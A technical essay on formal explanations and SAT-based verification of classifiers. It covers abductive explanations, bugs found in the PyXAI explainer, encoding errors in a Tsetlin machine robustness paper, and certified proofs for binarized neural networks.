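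The lender's rules approve seven of the sixteen possible applicants, and the reason {*a*, *b*} covers four of those seven. The claim that this reason is enough for approval is about several inputs, so a single satisfying assignment does not protect it against a faulty encoding. Someone has to prove the encoder correct for every input.

### What an explanation costs to find

The search needs no solver if the classifier is monotonic, meaning that raising a feature never lowers the class. The lender's model is monotonic if *b* and *d* are recoded as "no default" and "no high debt", because raising any feature can then only help the applicant. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) describes an algorithm for such models that tracks two inputs, one with the free features at their lowest values and one with them at their highest. If the model gives both inputs the original class,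 it also gives that class to every input in between.

For the loan, freeing the income makes the model refuse the lower input, so the algorithm fixes the income again. The same happens with the default. When collateral and debt are freed, the model still approves both inputs. The result is again {*a*, *b*}, and the algorithm runs the model at most twice for each feature. If the model predicts in polynomial time, the algorithm also runs in polynomial time.

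Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, sorts model families by the cost of finding one explanation:

| Cost | Model families |
|---|---|
| Polynomial time | decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers, monotonic classifiers |
| Hard in the worst case, efficient in practice | decision lists, random forests, boosted trees |
| Hard in the worst case and in practice | neural networks, Bayesian networks |

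Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, note that many other model-auditing problems may also be solvable in practice despite being hard in the worst case. Marques-Silva sees no observable progress on plain abductive explanations for neural networks since the first experiments in 2019.

Random forests are at least as hard to explain as rule sets because every set of approval rules can be turned into a forest. Izza and colleagues build one tree for each rule, and that tree votes for approval when its rule fires. For *n* rules, they add *n* − 1 trees that always vote for approval, so one firing rule is enough for a majority. The lender's two rules would become a forest of three trees.

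Boosted trees add up real-valued scores instead of counting votes. In an example from Izza and colleagues, six small trees assign iris flowers to three species. A flower with a petal length of 1.4 scores 0.72284 for *setosa*, −0.40355 for *versicolor* and −0.41645 for *virginica*, so the model predicts *setosa*. If the petal length stays fixed and the other features vary, the scores for *setosa* and *virginica* cannot change. The score for *versicolor* can rise only to 0.64125, still below the score for *setosa*, so the petal length alone is sufficient for the prediction.

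In larger models, finding a rival class's best possible score is an optimisation problem. Izza and colleagues solve it with a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies required clauses while maximising a weighted sum. Each feature tested may need one run per rival class, so a model with 100 features and ten classes could need 900 runs. To save time, they keep the solver's state between runs, reuse conflicts it has already found, and stop a run once it is clear whether the rival's score can reach the predicted class's score. They report that their methods scale to realistic models and often outperform solvers with built-in arithmetic.

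### Errors in an explainer

PyXAI is a Python library that computes abductive and contrastive explanations for tree-based models. Its website advertises them as correct, in contrast to those of SHAP and LIME. Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested the library in *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* (2025). They checked its output against the definitions above and found abductive explanations that were not sufficient, others that were sufficient but not minimal, and errors in contrastive explanations.

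PyXAI's developers replied in *About the paper “Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers”*, confirming one bug in how the library handled ties in two-class random forests. When the number of trees is even, each class may get half the votes, so the model needs a tie-breaking rule. If an explainer counts ties as positive while the model counts them as negative, it will accept feature values as enough for a positive decision even when they guarantee only half the votes. The developers say such errors seem infrequent in practice, and according to PyXAI's *Release Notes*, version 1.1.1 addresses the reported bugs.

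A stored proof would not have exposed this bug if the encoder had used the same wrong tie rule. Izza and colleagues avoid the problem in their own method by treating every tie as a counterexample. Their explanations are then sufficient no matter how the model breaks ties, although they may include a feature that isn't needed.

The developers attribute the more numerous failures of minimality to a difference in definitions. PyXAI explains a decision by the conditions in the trees, such as "age over 5", instead of by the input's own values, such as "age 25". In the developers' example, a model gives a positive answer for people over 5 who are either at most 30 or unvaccinated. For an unvaccinated 25-year-old, PyXAI gives two explanations:

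- over 5 and at most 30
- over 5 and unvaccinated

Huang and colleagues count the second explanation as an error because the value "age 25" is sufficient without the vaccination status. But the second explanation also covers an unvaccinated 40-year-old, whom "age 25" does not cover. The developers have a good case, since both definitions are reasonable. A receipt should therefore specify whether its explanation consists of values or conditions. The two definitions agree for the lender's model, because its features are already yes/no conditions.

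They also disagree about contrastive explanations. Under Huang and colleagues' definition, age is a contrastive explanation for the 25-year-old because some other age would change the answer. The developers object that this does not tell the person which age, and that turning 26 would not change the answer. Their version gives two options, being at most 5 or being over 30 and vaccinated. The person could achieve only the second, by waiting and getting the vaccine.

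Some of the contrastive explanations that Huang and colleagues reported as errors have another cause. An encoder that uses separate variables for "over 5" and "over 30" needs a clause that makes the second imply the first. PyXAI's developers call such clauses a domain theory, and say that the tool gives correct answers in the reported examples when the theory is included. Without it, the solver also considers people who are over 30 but not over 5. A proof of sufficiency remains valid, because it still covers all real inputs along with some impossible ones. But the solver may return an impossible person as a counterexample. A receipt that requires each counterexample to list actual values would reveal the mistake, because no age meets both conditions.

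Another approach is to prove the explainer itself correct. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) lists certification of computed results among the requirements for explanations that people can trust. Hurault and Marques-Silva did this for monotonic classifiers in 2023, using the Coq proof assistant to prove the explanation algorithms correct. Their proof covers every run, so no explanation needs its own proof. The algorithm also gets its answers by running the classifier, so a faulty translation into clauses cannot affect it. But it works only for monotonic classifiers, which excludes most of the models that require a solver. In his 2026 talk, Marques-Silva cites only one work on certified explainers. For non-monotonic models, checking each explanation separately is the more general method.

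### Inputs that never occur

An abductive explanation holds for every combination of the free features, including combinations that no real person has. With a hundred features, the great majority of combinations will usually be of this kind. One could object that a guarantee about people who cannot exist is of little use to the applicant.

The sufficiency claim is still true, because whatever holds for all combinations of features holds for the ones that can occur. But the explanation may be longer than necessary. Suppose the lender calls an income stable only if the applicant has never defaulted. Then no applicant can have both a stable income and a prior default, so the stable income is enough by itself. The deletion algorithm still keeps the applicant's default history in the explanation, because it counts an impossible applicant with both as a counterexample.

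The usual remedy is to restrict the definition to inputs that satisfy known constraints. Cooper and Amgoud (2023), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, give it as follows:

for every input **x** that satisfies the constraints: if *x<sub>j</sub>* = *v<sub>j</sub>* for all *j* in *X*, then the model gives **x** the same class as **v**.

The constraints are additional clauses in the formula, and the deletion algorithm works as before. In the loan example, the clause ¬*a* ∨ ¬*b* is enough to reduce the explanation to {*a*}. Cooper and Amgoud prove that every ordinary abductive explanation contains one that is minimal under the constraints, so using the constraints never requires a larger explanation.

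But it can produce explanations that have little to do with the model. In one of their examples, a model gives class 1 exactly when feature *f*<sub>1</sub> is 0, and the constraints imply that *f*<sub>1</sub> is 0 whenever *f*<sub>2</sub> is 0. Then *f*<sub>2</sub> = 0 counts as a minimal sufficient reason for class 1, although the model never uses *f*<sub>2</sub>. A company could use this to cite a harmless feature in place of the one its model uses.

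A decision can also have a great many such explanations. Cooper and Amgoud describe a model that reads only its last feature, which is constrained to be 1 exactly when the number of 1s among the other features is at least half the total number of features, rounded down. With 21 features, an input of all ones has 184,757 minimal explanations. One is the last feature alone, and the rest are all the sets of ten features from the other twenty.

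Cooper and Amgoud therefore compare explanations by coverage, the set of possible inputs to which an explanation applies. They discard any explanation whose coverage lies strictly inside that of another. In the first example this removes *f*<sub>2</sub> = 0, and in the second it leaves only the last feature. The comparison makes the search considerably harder in the worst case. Using a sample of inputs instead of the whole space reduces the computation, but the explanations of different decisions may no longer be consistent.

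The receipt also depends on the constraints being true. If someone with a stable income and a prior default applied, the proof for {*a*} would not apply to them, and the lender's model might refuse the loan. The receipt should therefore list the constraints separately from the model's clauses, so that the recipient can question them. Constraints can be checked against past records, since one real applicant who violates a constraint shows that it is false.

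One can also weight inputs by how likely they are, instead of excluding some, and accept a set of features that determines the class with high probability. If all sixteen applicants were equally likely, an applicant with a stable income would have a five in eight chance of approval. Marques-Silva notes that adding a feature to such a probabilistic explanation can lower the probability, so a single pass of the deletion algorithm no longer guarantees a minimal set.

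## A Tsetlin machine, whose rules vote

The lender's model approves an applicant as soon as one rule fires. In a Tsetlin machine, half the rules vote for a class and half vote against it, so no single rule settles the outcome. *The Tsetlin Machine* (Granmo, 2018) starts from a design like the lender's, with an "or" over the rules, then replaces the "or" with a vote to cope better with noisy data. The vote makes the formulas much larger and creates new ways to encode the model incorrectly.

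Przybysz, Bhattarai and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Properties of Tsetlin Machines*, describe their work as the first to check the robustness of these machines with a SAT solver. They illustrate the voting with a toy model of film reviews, whose features record which words occur. Three of its four rules are:

- positive: "truly" occurs, and "depressive", "long" and "worst" do not
- positive: none of "boring", "worst", "long" and "pretentious" occurs
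- negative: none of "excellent", "good" and "like" occurs

All three rules fire on the comment "How truly, friendly, charming, and cordial is this unpretentious old serial". The fourth rule, also negative, does not fire, so the comment is classified as positive by two votes to one. If the writer had added the word "long", neither positive rule would have fired, and the comment would have been classified as negative by one vote to none. A neighbourhood claim for this comment therefore fails at a single flip.

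### What the encoder reads from a trained machine

A trained Tsetlin machine is a table of integers, each the state of one literal in one rule. A machine with 2,000 rules over 784 pixels and their negations therefore stores about 3.1 million integers. They stop changing when training ends, and the encoder's output depends only on which half of its range each one is in.

Which half of the states puts a literal into the rule depends on the paper's convention. It is the upper half in *Scalable Bayesian Network Structure Learning Using Tsetlin Machine* and the lower half in *The Tsetlin Machine Goes Deep* (2025). An encoder that follows the wrong convention builds each rule from exactly the literals that training left out, so any resulting proof applies to a different model.

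An encoder can also mishandle empty rules. An "and" of no literals is true, so a rule from which training excluded every literal would vote on every input. Granmo's algorithm deletes such rules at the end of training. *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines* (Abeyrathna, El Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) gives a convention with the same effect, in which an empty rule outputs 1 during training and 0 afterwards. If an encoder keeps the empty rules and translates them literally, each one adds a permanent vote that the running model doesn't have. Rules that contain both a feature and its negation, which Przybysz and colleagues say can arise from inconsistent training data, don't cause this problem because they never fire in either the model or the formula.

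### Counting votes in clauses

Przybysz and colleagues give each rule a variable, as in the loan example, and count the rules that fire with a sequential counter. This goes through the rules in a fixed order and keeps a running total. Let *v<sub>i</sub>* stand for "rule *i* fires" and *r<sub>i,j</sub>* for "at least *j* of the first *i* rules fire". Then

*r<sub>i,j</sub>* ↔ (*v<sub>i</sub>* ∧ *r<sub>i−1,j−1</sub>*) ∨ *r<sub>i−1,j</sub>*.

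At least *j* of the first *i* rules fire if *j* of the earlier ones already did, or if *j* − 1 of them did and rule *i* fires too. Four short clauses express this. For three rules, of which the first and third fire, the counter has these values:

| Rules counted so far | Does the last of them fire? | At least 1 | At least 2 | At least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | true | false | false |
| 2 | no | true | false | false |
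| 3 | yes | true | true | false |

The bottom row contains the total, since the number of "true" entries equals the number of rules that fired.

The positive rules have one counter and the negative rules another. For each *j*, a variable *o<sub>j</sub>* represents the condition that if at least *j* negative rules fire, then at least *j* positive rules do. The output variable *o* is true when all the *o<sub>j</sub>* are. It is supposed to be true exactly when the machine outputs yes.

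The counters make up most of the formula. A machine with *n* rules has *n*/2 of each polarity, and each counter must be able to count up to *n*/2, so it has (*n*/2)<sup>2</sup> variables. With 2,000 rules, the two counters have two million variables in total and about eight million clauses. Nearly half of the variables are trivial because they represent impossible counts, such as "at least five of the first three", which unit propagation immediately sets to false. But doubling the number of rules still quadruples the number of counter variables. The most accurate machine in the paper, which classifies 99.3% of handwritten test digits correctly, has 8,000 rules and would need 32 million counter variables. Przybysz and colleagues report only its accuracy and verify smaller machines.

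### Asking about flipped bits

To test a neighbourhood claim, the encoder adds a flip variable for each feature. A feature keeps its original value if its flip variable is false and takes the opposite value if the variable is true. Another sequential counter limits the number of flips, and a final condition requires the output to differ from the original class. If the solver finds a satisfying assignment, the flip variables show which features to change.

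The flip counter is small because it only has to count to one more than the limit. For five flips of a 784-pixel image, it has 784 × 6 = 4,704 variables. The number of inputs that one certificate covers is large. It is the number of ways to choose at most five of the 784 pixels:

1 + 784 + 306,936 + 80,007,984 + 15,621,558,876 + 2,436,963,184,656 = 2,452,665,059,237

A program that classified a million images a second would need 28 days to try these 2.4 trillion images. It would need 80 seconds for three flips, and for one flip there are only 785 images to try. The solver is therefore of little use at one flip, because running the model on every neighbour is simpler and easier to trust.

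### The experiments of 2023

Przybysz and colleagues trained three models on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, after turning each grey pixel into one bit. The models had 500, 1,000 and 2,000 rules and classified between 97.4% and 98.3% of the test digits correctly. For each model, they picked 20 random images of each digit and ran the solver Glucose on each image for up to 300 seconds on a desktop computer. The table shows how many of the 200 images the solver proved robust, how many it found a counterexample for, and how many it left undecided.

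| Flips allowed | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 171 robust, 29 not, 0 open | 184 robust, 16 not, 0 open | 184 robust, 16 not, 0 open |
| 3 | 45 robust, 117 not, 38 open | 29 robust, 28 not, 143 open | 5 robust, 2 not, 193 open |
| 5 | 0 robust, 124 not, 76 open | 0 robust, 12 not, 188 open | 0 robust, 0 not, 200 open |

The solver did not prove any image robust against five flips for any of the three models, so these tests produced no certificate for 2.4 trillion images. Every case it settled at five flips was a counterexample. It settled fewer cases for models with more rules and took longer on them even at one flip, where the average time rose from 0.92 seconds for the smallest model to 13.85 seconds for the largest.

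Robustness rates computed from the settled cases alone would be misleading. For the largest model at three flips, five of the seven settled images are robust, but the other 193 may or may not be. The table gives useful bounds for the smallest model, where at least 45 and at most 83 of the 200 images are robust against three flips.

A counterexample with one flip is also a counterexample for a limit of three or five. If all the tests used the same 200 images, as the description suggests, the largest model is not robust against five flips on at least 16 of them, although the solver settled none of those cases within the time limit. Testing one flip first and reusing the counterexamples for the higher limits would have avoided that work.

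The second set of tests used film reviews from IMDB, with one feature for each of the 5,000 most frequent words. Two models with 1,000 rules differed in a training parameter *s*, which controls how readily a rule includes literals. The test set consisted of 100 reviews that both models classified correctly.

| | *s* = 20 | *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Literals per rule, on average | 225 | 173 |
| Test accuracy | 76.65% | 82.53% |
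| Proved robust, 1 flip | 36 | 56 |
| Proved robust, 3 flips | 0 | 17 |
| Proved robust, 5 flips | 0 | 8 |

The model with shorter rules was more accurate, and the solver settled more of its cases and proved more of them robust. Comparing only two models gives weak evidence about rule length in general.

For eight reviews, the solver proved robustness against five flips. Each result covers about 26 quadrillion (2.6 × 10<sup>16</sup>) combinations of words. Przybysz and colleagues write that there are more than 120 billion, which is true, but the actual number is about 200,000 times larger.

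Five flips were feasible here but not for the digits, possibly because the machines were trained with different targets *T* for the vote total. As Granmo explains, feedback to the rules fades as the total approaches *T*. The digit models had targets of 25 or 50, so training did little to widen their margins beyond that. The review models had a target of 1,280, more than their 500 positive rules could reach, so training kept pushing towards larger margins. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

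They also trained a third review model with the same settings as the second. The two models had identical accuracy, but the solver found that they were not equivalent. They classified one of 100 test reviews differently even without any flips.

These 2023 results come from one solver with a short time limit, so the cases that timed out may still be solvable with more time or a different solver. Przybysz and colleagues also tried a solver with built-in counting constraints, but it ran out of memory. No later study seems to have repeated or extended the SAT tests on Tsetlin machines. Abeyrathna and colleagues look for input changes that reach a chosen level of confidence, but they use Bayesian optimisation, a form of guided trial and error, on a machine whose rules fire with certain probabilities. This method can find a good change but cannot prove that no smaller one exists.

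### Ten machines and one decision

A single Tsetlin machine outputs yes or no. To recognise ten digits, a model uses ten machines and predicts the digit whose machine has the highest vote total. Przybysz and colleagues tested each machine separately, so a "robust" image in their MNIST results is one for which a single machine's yes or no output stays the same. This does not guarantee that the model's predicted digit stays the same.

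Suppose an image of a 3 gives the machine for 3 a total of +9 and the machine for 8 a total of +1. A few flips lower the first total to +2 and raise the second to +4. Neither machine has changed its answer, so certificates for both would hold, but the model now reads an 8. The opposite can happen too. If the total for 3 falls from +9 to −1 while all the others stay below −5, its machine has changed its answer, but 3 still has the highest total. (Elsewhere, the paper says that the winner must also have answered yes, and then this image would have no digit at all.)

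Ten certificates are enough when only one machine answers yes. If that machine keeps its yes and the other nine keep their no, its total stays the highest. When two machines answer yes, the formula has to compare their totals directly. The 3 beats the 8 if

(positive votes for 3) + (negative votes for 8) > (positive votes for 8) + (negative votes for 3).

Each side of this comparison counts the votes of one machine's 2,000 rules. A sequential counter for each side has four million variables, so each rival digit adds eight million. With a quarter as many variables, the solver failed on all 200 images at five flips. The film reviews avoid this problem because they have only two classes, so one machine is the whole model.

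### Where the printed formula differs from the model

Some of the paper's formulas don't match its definitions. Its code is public and may differ from the printed text.

The first mismatch is that a tie is a no in the paper's definition but a yes in the formula. The paper defines the machine's output as no if the negative votes equal or outnumber the positive ones, whereas the output variable *o* is true whenever the positive votes equal or outnumber the negative ones. In a machine with one positive rule, which fires when *x*<sub>1</sub> is true, and one negative rule, which fires when *x*<sub>2</sub> is true, each counter has a single variable, and *o* is equivalent to "if the negative rule fires, so does the positive one".

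| *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> | Votes for and against | Class by the definition | Class by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 and 0 | no | yes |
| 0, 1 | 0 and 1 | no | no |
| 1, 0 | 1 and 0 | yes | yes |
| 1, 1 | 1 and 1 | no | yes |

On the input (1, 1), both rules fire, and the definition gives no but the formula gives yes. The definition and the formula also disagree on (0, 0), where no rule fires.

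This can produce a false certificate. Under the definition, the input (1, 0) is a yes, and flipping either bit creates a tie, which is a no. In the formula, both ties are still a yes, so with a correctly enforced limit of one flip, the solver would prove the input robust and a proof checker would accept the proof. For an input that is a no, the error instead produces false counterexamples, which anyone can detect by running the model on them.

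The paper includes a theorem that the encoding is correct, but its proof starts by taking "the machine answers yes" to mean "at least as many negative rules fire as positive ones", which is backwards. On every input in the paper's worked example, exactly one of the four rules fires, so a tie never occurs and the example doesn't reveal the mismatch. Granmo's original machine answers yes on a tie, so the formula is right for that machine but wrong for the one the paper defines. Swapping the two counters in the last step and negating the result fixes the formula.

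The second mismatch is in the flip limit. The sequential counter is a list of definitions, and its last variable is true when the number of flips has reached the forbidden value. To enforce the limit, the encoder should keep the definitions and require that last variable to be false. The printed formula instead negates the whole list, which only requires at least one definition to fail. The solver can always break one, for example by giving the first counter variable the wrong value. Nothing else in the formula uses the counter variables, so the solver can flip any number of features.

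For the two-rule machine with input (1, 0) and a limit of one flip, the solver can flip both features, reach (0, 1), and report that the input isn't robust. This verdict is correct by the paper's definition, but only by luck, because the counterexample exceeds the limit.

The published results show that the program must have enforced the limit in some other way. With the printed formula, the limit makes no difference to the answer, but in the tests the smallest model had 29 counterexamples at one flip and 117 at three. The results don't show how the program handled ties. If it used the printed output variable while the running model followed the definition, some of the "robust" verdicts could be wrong.

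Two other printed tests have related faults. The formula for the equivalence of two machines puts the counters' definitions inside an "if and only if", where the solver could again violate them and report a difference between a machine and an exact copy of itself. The finding about the two review models still holds because they disagree on an actual review. The test of whether a model is robust on a given share of a dataset requires only one satisfying assignment, which can show that one version of each input keeps its class, but robustness requires that every version within the limit does. The experiments avoided this problem by testing each input separately and counting the results.

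### Proofs that the clauses match the count

An ordinary SAT proof starts from the clauses, so it cannot reveal mistakes made in writing them. *Certified CNF Translations for Pseudo-Boolean Solving* (Gocht, Martins and colleagues, 2022) extends the proof to cover the translation into clauses. It starts from pseudo-Boolean constraints, each of which requires a weighted sum of literals to reach some number, with a true literal counting as 1 and a false one as 0. Votes already have this form, and so do clauses, because "*a* or *b* or *c*" means *a* + *b* + *c* ≥ 1 (*Certified MaxSAT Preprocessing*, 2024). One proof can therefore contain both the counts and the clauses. The proof system is VeriPB, and *Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB* (Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2026) describes its checker, which has a formally verified backend.

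In this language, the question about a digit is short. A rule with *m* literals takes two constraints: one requires all *m* literals to be true if the rule fires, and the other requires the rule to fire if they are all true. The flip limit takes one constraint over the 784 pixels, and requiring the opposite class takes one over all the votes. A machine with 2,000 rules therefore needs 4,002 constraints, compared with about eight million clauses for the counters alone.

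The proof then introduces the counter variables one by one and derives the clauses from them. Take three votes, and let *r* mean "at least two of the three". *Certifying Parity Reasoning Efficiently Using Pseudo-Boolean Proofs* (2022) has a worked example that introduces a variable of exactly this kind. Two constraints define it:

- 2¬*r* + *v*<sub>1</sub> + *v*<sub>2</sub> + *v*<sub>3</sub> ≥ 2
- 2*r* + ¬*v*<sub>1</sub> + ¬*v*<sub>2</sub> + ¬*v*<sub>3</sub> ≥ 2

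If *r* is true, the first constraint requires at least two votes. If *r* is false, the second requires at least two votes to be missing. The checker can accept both constraints without further evidence about the model, because *r* is a new variable and one of its two values always satisfies them.

Now let *s* mean "at least one of the first two". Half of its definition is ¬*s* + *v*<sub>1</sub> + *v*<sub>2</sub> ≥ 1. Adding this to the second constraint for *r* gives

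¬*s* + 2*r* + (*v*<sub>1</sub> + ¬*v*<sub>1</sub>) + (*v*<sub>2</sub> + ¬*v*<sub>2</sub>) + ¬*v*<sub>3</sub> ≥ 3.

Each bracket equals 1, which leaves ¬*s* + 2*r* + ¬*v*<sub>3</sub> ≥ 1. At least one of the three literals must then be true, which gives the clause ¬*s* ∨ *r* ∨ ¬*v*<sub>3</sub>. This means that if one of the first two votes is cast and the third is also cast, at least two votes are cast. This is one of the four clauses that define *r* in the sequential counter, and the others follow similarly.

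Gocht and colleagues built a general framework for such derivations. Oertel's doctoral thesis, *Certifying Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), presents a version that begins with the sequential counter and then covers two other families of encodings. The solver still works only with clauses and needs no new reasoning, and its refutation becomes the last part of a longer proof that starts from the counting constraints. Nobody seems to have applied this to a Tsetlin machine yet, although the machine's counters are of the kind the framework covers. In 2025, Myreen, Nordström and colleagues still described most pseudo-Boolean proof logging as proof-of-concept work.

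A proof of this kind would expose the tie error if the constraints followed the paper's definition. In the two-rule example, the search for a no would start from the constraint "the negative votes are at least as many as the positive ones". The printed formula encodes a no as two clauses, *x*<sub>2</sub> and ¬*x*<sub>1</sub>. The clause ¬*x*<sub>1</sub> does not follow from the constraint, because on (1, 1) the constraint is true and the clause is false. The translation proof therefore could not be completed.

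The check would miss the flip-limit error, because the error makes the formula weaker and a weaker formula still follows from the constraints. But the error cannot lead to a false certificate, because if no assignment satisfies the weaker formula, none satisfies the stricter one. It can only produce false counterexamples, which one can recognise by counting the flips.

The translation proof still assumes that the counting constraints describe the model. In *Towards a Certifying Grounder*, Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues (2026) call the difference between what people specify and what the solver receives the "trust gap". They narrow it by also certifying an earlier step, from a specification in first-order logic to clauses, but somebody still has to write the specification correctly. For a Tsetlin machine, any mistake in that description would now have to be in 4,002 constraints instead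 of millions of clauses, and a short independent program could compare the 4,000 that describe rules with the stored model. One of the remaining two contains the tie rule, as a single number. To search for a no, that constraint requires the negative votes minus the positive votes to be at least 0 if a tie is a no, and at least 1 if a tie is a yes. Either version can lead to a valid proof, so finding the right one means running the deployed program on an input with equal votes.

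## Binarized neural networks with formally checked proofs

The rules of a Tsetlin machine vote once, and the totals determine the answer. A binarized neural network stacks such votes in layers, where each neuron takes a vote over its true/false inputs and passes one true/false value to the next layer. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) translates such a network into logic and describes the result as the first exact Boolean representation of a deep neural network.

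Ordinary neural networks are harder to verify exactly because they compute with floating-point numbers. Jia and Rinard (2020) report in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* that the exact verifiers for such networks ignore rounding errors, and that an attacker can exploit these errors to find misclassified inputs for a network that a verifier has declared robust.

### From weights to a vote

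In a binarized network, every weight is +1 or −1. A neuron adds up its inputs with these signs, then shifts and rescales the sum by constants fixed in training, a step called batch normalization. It outputs "true" if the result is at least zero.

Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*, work through a neuron with three inputs, each +1 or −1. All three weights are +1 and the bias is −2. The normalization adds 0.37, multiplies by 0.8 and adds 2, so the neuron outputs "true" when

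0.8 × (*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>3</sub> − 2 + 0.37) + 2 ≥ 0,

which simplifies to *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>3</sub> ≥ −0.87. If each input is written as a bit *b*, with *x* = 2*b* − 1, the condition becomes *b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub> + *b*<sub>3</sub> ≥ 1.065. The left side is a whole number, so rounding the threshold up to 2 changes nothing. The neuron outputs "true" exactly when at least two of its three inputs are true.

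An input with weight −1 enters the count negated. Every neuron is therefore a cardinality constraint with an output *y*:

(*l*<sub>1</sub> + … + *l<sub>n</sub>* ≥ *k*) ↔ *y*.

The vote of a Tsetlin machine has the same form. If a machine has 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative rules and a tie counts as no, it outputs yes exactly when the number of positive rules that fire plus the number of negative rules that don't fire is at least 1,001. A single rule also has this form, because an "and" of *m* literals means "at least *m* of these *m*".

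A negative multiplier in the normalization reverses the inequality, so the neuron outputs "true" when the count is *at most* some number. Jia and Rinard's formula switches both the direction and the rounding. The printed instructions of Narodytska and colleagues change only the rounding, so an encoder that followed them literally would make such a neuron behave in almost the opposite way.

The last layer computes a score for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. To compare two classes, Narodytska and colleagues subtract one class's weights from the other's. An input cancels out where the two weights agree and counts double where they differ, so each comparison is again a cardinality constraint.

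### Millions of clauses for a few hundred neurons

Narodytska and colleagues encoded each neuron as clauses using a sequential counter, the same kind of running total used to count a Tsetlin machine's votes. A neuron with *n* inputs and threshold *k* needs about *n* × *k* counter variables, with four clauses for each. In a network with 100 inputs and hidden layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons, the counters take 3.5 million variables and about 14 million clauses if each neuron's threshold is half its number of inputs. Baluta and colleagues used a more compact encoding based on sorting circuits for a network of this shape, and their largest formulas still had about 6.2 million clauses.

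To make the search easier, Narodytska and colleagues also tried splitting the network after its first layer. One solver call finds a permitted change to the image and records the first layer's outputs. A second call checks whether the remaining layers would misclassify the image given those outputs. If they wouldn't, the refutation usually depends on only some of the outputs. Those outputs are a sufficient reason for the remaining layers to classify the image correctly, so the solver can rule out every pattern that shares them.

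The tests used three sets of digit images, with 200 images in each test. The direct version settled between 104 and 196 images and the split version between 116 and 198, so the split made little difference overall. The paper lists 138 images as "certifiably" robust when every pixel may change by one grey level, and at most four images when every pixel may change by five. Here "certifiably" means that the search ended without a counterexample, so anyone who relies on the result has to trust the solver.

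Jia and Rinard removed the counters from the formula. Their solver MiniSatCS, an extension of MiniSat, stores each neuron as a single constraint and tracks how many of the neuron's inputs are already true or false. They report that this made verification more than a hundred times faster than with the unmodified solver. But standard proof formats such as LRAT contain only clauses. When MiniSatCS infers a value from a count, an LRAT checker has no clauses from which to confirm the inference, so the solver's answers had no certificates.

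### One line per neuron

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, added counting to every stage: the formula file, the solver, the proof format and the checker. Their solver, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, reads a neuron as one line that starts with the letter b:

`b 1 -2 3 0 2 4 0`

The numbers before the first 0 are the literals *x*<sub>1</sub>, ¬*x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub>. The 2 is the threshold and the 4 is the output, so the line makes *x*<sub>4</sub> true exactly when at least two of the three literals are true.

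The fictitious lender's model from the loan example fits into three such lines, which replace its nine clauses:

- `b 1 -2 0 2 5 0` (the first rule fires if both its conditions hold)
- `b 3 -4 0 2 6 0` (the same for the second rule)
- `b 5 6 0 1 7 0` (one firing rule is enough for approval)

A Tsetlin machine with 2,000 rules and a limit on flips would need 2,002 such lines. Yang and colleagues did not test rule classifiers, so nobody knows yet whether their speed-ups would carry over.

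During the search, the solver tracks how many of each neuron's literals are true and how many are still unassigned. These two counts and the threshold *k* are enough for every inference.

| Output | Count | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| true | true + open = *k* | every open literal must be true |
| true | true + open < *k* | conflict |
| false | true = *k* − 1 | every open literal must be false |
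| false | true ≥ *k* | conflict |
| open | true ≥ *k* | the output is true |
| open | true + open < *k* | the output is false |

In the example line, suppose *x*<sub>4</sub> is false and the solver guesses that *x*<sub>3</sub> is true. One literal is then true, one fewer than the threshold, so the other two must be false. This makes *x*<sub>1</sub> false and *x*<sub>2</sub> true.

The solver can justify each such inference with an ordinary clause. For a neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50, there are about 10<sup>29</sup> different clauses stating that a particular set of 50 true inputs makes the output true. No formula could list them all, but the solver writes down only those that its search uses. Yang and colleagues also keep these clauses short, because a shorter clause rules out more assignments. If 60 inputs are true and the output is false, their conflict clause includes 50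 of the inputs, whereas MiniSatCS includes all 60.

### A proof with clauses and counts

Yang and colleagues illustrate their proof format with a small unsatisfiable formula. It contains the neuron above and these four conditions:

- clause 1: *x*<sub>1</sub> ∨ ¬*x*<sub>2</sub>
- clause 2: ¬*x*<sub>1</sub> ∨ *x*<sub>3</sub>
- clause 3: ¬*x*<sub>4</sub>
- a parity constraint: an odd number of *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub> are true

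Without its bookkeeping lines, the proof is as follows.

| Line of the proof | New clause | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| `i cb 4 -1 -3 0 1 u 3 0` | ¬*x*<sub>1</sub> ∨ ¬*x*<sub>3</sub> | the neuron, with *x*<sub>4</sub> false by clause 3 |
| `i cb 5 2 -3 0 1 u 3 0` | *x*<sub>2</sub> ∨ ¬*x*<sub>3</sub> | the neuron, with *x*<sub>4</sub> false by clause 3 |
| `6 -3 0 4 1 5 0` | ¬*x*<sub>3</sub> | clauses 4, 1 and 5 |
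| `7 -1 0 6 2 0` | ¬*x*<sub>1</sub> | clauses 6 and 2 |
| `8 -2 0 7 1 0` | ¬*x*<sub>2</sub> | clauses 7 and 1 |
| `i cx 9 1 2 3 0 1 0` | *x*<sub>1</sub> ∨ *x*<sub>2</sub> ∨ *x*<sub>3</sub> | the parity constraint |
| `10 0 7 6 9 8 0` | empty clause | clauses 7, 6, 9 and 8 |

Lines that begin with a number work like the LRAT lines in the loan example. Lines that begin with `i cb` derive a clause from a count. To check line 4, the checker assumes the new clause is false, which makes *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub> true. The neuron then has two true literals and reaches its threshold, but its output is false. This contradiction proves the clause.

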